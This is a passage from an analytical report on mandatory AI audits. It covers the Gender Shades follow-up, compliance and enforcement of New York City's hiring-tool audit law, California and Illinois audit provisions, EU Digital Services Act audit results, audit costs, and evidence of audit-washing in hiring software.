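| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
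| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates for these women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The set contained 271 such women, so Microsoft's program went from misclassifying about 56 of them to about four. Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had named in 2018, had error rates close to the other companies' original rates.

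If the whole industry had been getting better, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. This suggests that publicity made a difference, but no one had tested those two companies in 2017, so they may have started out even worse and improved. Five companies are also too few to rule out other explanations. For example, the three in the first audit may already have been preparing updates.

The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so companies that knew what to expect may have scored better than they would have on new ones. IBM had tested its new version on a similar collection of politicians' photographs and found an error rate of about 3.5%, far below the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM's test used different photographs and settings, but a customer who had seen only its figure would have expected far fewer mistakes.

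Whether anyone should use such software remained an open question even after its error rate fell. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guessed gender.

Gender Shades compared named competitors on the same cases, and its follow-up checked what they had done since. New York City's law requires neither. Each employer posts its figures, if any, on its own website, and the figures cover different pools of applicants, so an employer choosing between two screening tools can't easily use them to find out which is fairer. The city could fix part of this by collecting the summaries in one public database, with the name and version of each tool.

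### Leaked cases and lawsuits

Publishing everything would ruin some tests, because developers could train their systems on the published cases. An auditor can avoid this by publishing its methods and a few examples straight away, and the full set of cases only after it stops using the test. Other researchers could then look for faulty cases, though later than they would like.

Companies worry more about being sued. If the supermarket publishes an impact ratio of 0.75, a woman whom its screener rejected has good initial evidence for a disparate-impact claim. For her, this is one of the main benefits of publication, since she could hardly have obtained that figure on her own. But the supermarket can foresee such a claim and may ask for an audit too narrow to find anything. If the audit is voluntary, the supermarket can also hire the auditor through its lawyers and try to keep the results confidential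 as legal advice.

American lending law encourages lenders to test themselves for discrimination by letting them keep the results private. A lender might, for example, send in matched testers who pose as borrowers. Under a rule from the 1990s, regulators and applicants generally can't obtain the results if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. The lender loses this protection if it publishes the results or uses them to defend itself, and tests that the government requires aren't protected. A borrower harmed by discrimination that a test uncovers may never hear of it.

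Illinois's secrecy rule is weaker. The General Assembly's text exempts the unredacted audit report and the auditor's working papers from public-records requests if the state receives them. A journalist could not get them through such a request, but the exemption would not by itself stop a court from ordering a developer to produce its own copy in a lawsuit.

Under California's SB 813, when someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the enacted text as reproduced by GovBuddy. Suppose the supermarket were in California and a rejected applicant sued it. The chain could show that a competent auditor had tested the screener by a recognised method and found no effect of applicants' names. The court would weigh this against the applicant's arguments, which might be that the auditor had tested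 an earlier version, or that the real problem was how the screener treated career gaps, which the matched pairs had held fixed.

This is a sensible compromise. If an audit settled the case, companies would have a reason to buy the most lenient one, and people harmed by something the auditor never tested would have no remedy. If courts ignored audits, companies would have less reason to pay for good ones. The clause does not specify how much an unfavourable audit should count against a company, so that is left to the ordinary rules of evidence. The law does not make a company liable merely for failing to meet one of the standards.

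SB 813 does not require anyone to publish the audits. State-designated organisations must report every year to the legislature and a state agency, but only on matters such as their methods, governance and funding. A lawsuit may therefore be the first time anyone outside the company reads the findings of some Californian audits.

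## What existing mandates have achieved

New York City's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act have produced audits, many of which reported problems. There is very little evidence that either law has made an AI system fairer or safer. The Illinois duty to audit frontier developers has not begun, so its effects are unknown.

### How many New York employers publish an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for the audits required by New York City's Local Law 144. In autumn 2023, a few months after the city began enforcing the law, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes in them.

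| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit | Published the required notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers published both documents. Students often ran out of time after clicking through nearly 20 pages, and some audits appeared in website footers or among privacy notices.

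These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law, because each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool. A job seeker who found nothing on a supermarket's website couldn't tell whether the chain used no such tool, used one outside the law's scope, or was hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The share of covered employers that published an audit could be anywhere from about 5% to 100%. It is about 5% if all 267 employers with New York jobs used covered tools, and 100% if only the 14 that published an audit did. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, but nobody outside those companies could check.

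The sample also leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or checkout jobs. Since the students did not submit applications, they could not see notices that employers sent to applicants privately.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found more audits in a longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and job. They found reports from only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had a successor from 2024. An employer that stopped using a tool would not need a new audit, so the 12 missing successors are not necessarily violations either.

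### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but most phone complaints would never have reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

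The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, but the gap is too large to explain by disagreement over a few borderline cases. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

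These 32 companies had at least published something, but an employer that ignored the law entirely faced even less risk of enforcement, because the department did not routinely look for employers without audits. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

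The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. The extremely low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misrouted. Rejected applicants also rarely know that a program rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits from stricter enforcement, but their account broadly agrees with DLA Piper's.

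The law's requirements appear unchanged in 2026, but the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a research division that can support data-heavy investigations. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine has emphasised enforcing existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy.

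WilmerHale lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities, alongside prices, subscriptions and workers' rights, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. This suggests that enforcement of Local Law 144 is more likely, though law firms also have a commercial reason to warn clients. Stronger evidence would be the department asking employers without a published audit what software they use.

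### What the New York audits found

In the audits that the Cornell students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the minimum under the four-fifths rule. But employers may have published mainly the good results. In a companion study, people in the audit industry told Lara Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the rule. Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

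Those interviews do not give a reliable failure rate, and auditors have an interest in saying there are many faults to find. Still, their account fits employers' incentives, because the city does not punish a low ratio but publishing one could help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down a report showing two low ratios, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

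The results look worse in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, where 53% of the audits had at least one group with an impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. Some of the low ratios probably arose by chance in small groups. Among the sets of results with low ratios, 41% showed a non-White group doing much worse than a White one, and the rest had no clear pattern. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall.

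The audits also left out many people. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each group's ratio could fall if all the applicants left out belonged to that group and the tool had rejected them all.

On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead spread the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% could still have been below 0.8. The true percentage depends on who declined to give their details, which can't be determined from the published figures.

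A few audits could not have found bias. In 16% of the reports, auditors used test data instead of real records. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios come out close to 1 however biased the tool is. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Readers also could not tell which employer's applicants an audit covered. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. This may be legal, since the rule allows employers to pool data, but a JetBlue applicant learns little about how JetBlue uses the tool.

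### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European audits are published much more reliably, because the Commission decides which platforms must be audited. In 2024, auditors assessed the first 19 platforms and search engines against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Every audit report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions.

The second round of audits covered 23 services, 21 of which had published reports by early December 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions, one positive opinion with comments (Snapchat), and one fully positive opinion (the adult video site Stripchat).

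These totals make the platforms look worse than the details do, because failing a single duty is enough for a negative overall opinion. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) compares the opinions on individual duties:

| Auditor's opinion on a duty | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

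In the second round, platforms failed an average of 6% of the duties that applied to them. Auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties. KPMG found that platforms also continued to have trouble with their terms and conditions, their procedures for reporting illegal content and their transparency reports.

The fall from 11% to 6% is the best sign so far that an AI-related audit mandate has changed what companies do. Platforms must respond in writing to negative findings, many of which are easy to fix, for instance by adding missing figures to a report. But the two rounds did not cover the same set of platforms, and a platform may get better at satisfying auditors without improving its service. No group of similar platforms went without audits, so researchers can't separate the effect of the audits from that of the Commission's investigations.

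Replacing the auditor could also explain some of the improvement. FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave more critical opinions than other auditors, including unfavourable ones on duties the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) argues that X switched firms instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. The sequence does not prove X's motive, but the law allowed X to drop a critical auditor after one round.

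The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its advertising library and researchers' access to data. It had opened that investigation before X's first audit, so the fine shows that the regulator can act but is not evidence that the audits work.

Researchers disagree more about the quality of the Digital Services Act's audits than about their purpose. Zornetta (2026) considers the audit duty one of the Act's most significant innovations, because critics had long treated platforms' transparency reports as public relations and outsiders had no way to verify them. But according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), the first audit reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. Publishing those benchmarks lets outsiders object to lenient ones, but a positive audit opinion may mean only that a platform met its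 own standard.

Duties that concern algorithms can be harder to audit than others. An auditor can check a complaints form by reading it, but to find out whether a platform uses children's personal data to target advertisements, they may need to create test accounts and see which advertisements those accounts receive. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined selected reports on the profiling of minors, recommender systems and advertising based on sensitive data. They note that little is known about how auditors check such duties, or how effective the checks are.

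### Whether any system got better

| Law | Audits carried out | Faults found | Systems improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | At least 116 by November 2024, out of an unknown number required | Low impact ratios in about half the published audits | No reliable evidence |
| EU Digital Services Act | 19 reports in the first round and 21 in the second | Negative opinions on 11% of duties, then 6% | Suggestive evidence of better compliance, but not of less harm |
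| Illinois act | None, because the duty starts in 2028 | None | None |

In New York, researchers cannot tell whether the audited tools have changed. Published audits often don't identify the version of a tool, and some employers replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. If an impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor may have fixed the tool, the applicants may have changed, or the auditor may have used different data.

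The clearest reported change is that one employer told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used such tools for jobs in New York City, although it used them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers consider what their software does and whether they need it. That is plausible, but abandoning a tool helps applicants only if the managers who replace it discriminate less, and the law does not require anyone to measure whether they do.

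The best evidence that audits can change behaviour therefore comes from the Gujarat pollution experiment and the follow-up to Gender Shades. Both relied on features that New York's law lacks, so their results give little reason to expect the law to succeed.

### What audits cost

There is little evidence on costs, and much of it is forecasts. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that verifying a high-risk AI system would cost its supplier €3,000 to €7,500, on top of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements. It assumed an average system costing about €170,000, so verification would add roughly 2% to 4% to that cost. The main duties of the law it was assessing have still not started, and most suppliers will be able to check their own systems.

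The calculation in a New York audit takes little effort once the data are in order, and the audit firm Eticas.ai has built software that automates it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data requirements and data reliability among the main difficulties. Gerchick and colleagues note that the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed also had trouble getting the data they needed.

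For an employer, the larger cost may come from discrimination claims after an audit is published. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants. That case involved open exclusion by age, not an unfavourable impact ratio, but it indicates how much a discrimination claim can cost.

Weak enforcement gives employers a reason to avoid all these costs. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe the city about $547,000 in fines for the missing audit. If the supermarket's audit cost $20,000, skipping it would save money on average whenever the chance of being fined the full amount was below about 4%. An employer expecting a bad result would have an even stronger reason to skip the audit.

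New York's mandate has also created work for outsiders. The city keeps no central collection of the audits, so six researchers had to spend hundreds of hours finding them and copying them out.

### When an audit gives false assurance

Ellen Goodman, a law professor, and Julia Trehu, a policy researcher, argued in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, can do harm by falsely assuring people that a company is following the law. The company gains a reputation for fairness, and the public has less reason to look closely than if it knew that nobody had checked.

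New York's experience gives this charge some support. When the law took effect, news reports said it made companies prove that their hiring software was not sexist or racist, but calculating selection rates cannot prove that. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues found that the published version of that audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

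The most detailed evidence comes from Pymetrics, a vendor of games-based tests that had paid for a study in which outside researchers audited its models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could not veto the findings. When the researchers pooled all the applications, every racial group's impact ratio was above 0.8, as the company had previously reported. They then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

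| Group | Selection rate, all applications | Ratio to the White rate | Positions with adverse impact | After correcting for many comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against Black people. The pooled ratio was 0.90, so someone who saw only the pooled figures would have had no reason to suspect this. The adverse impact occurred even though the games did not openly ask about race and Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

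The study has limits. Only about 40% of applicants had given their race, and a low ratio does not by itself make a test unlawful. The data also predate enforcement of Local Law 144. But the law still allows the kind of pooling that concealed these gaps.

Bommasani and colleagues found another harm that an audit of one employer would miss. Among people who applied for ten positions through Pymetrics, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would predict. When many employers buy from the same vendor, a person its models misjudge may have nowhere else to apply.

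Defenders of mandatory audits can accept all this and conclude that the laws need fixing, for example by setting clearer criteria. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A rule could ban random test data and require separate results for each employer and type of job. Lam and colleagues have shown that auditors can work to precise public criteria under the New York law. Better criteria would make published audits more informative, but would do nothing about employers that publish none.

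For those employers, the scope of the law has to change. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. A missing audit would then be much stronger evidence of a violation. The broader rule would also cover employers that barely use the scores, and some would pay for audits that protect few people. That tradeoff seems reasonable, since the present rule depends on how much weight the employer gives the score, which only the employer knows.

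A stronger regulator could achieve a good deal even without a new law. The Comptroller's staff reviewed companies whose audits were already public and found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one. The difference was due to skill and effort, and the department now has more staff to provide both.

The hardest reform is a duty to act on what an audit finds. The Digital Services Act requires only a response to the findings, and New York's law doesn't require even that. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio, though they admit that any such number would be somewhat arbitrary. On its own, a minimum would give employers with bad results another reason to hide them, so it would work better if auditors had to send every completed audit straight to the regulator.
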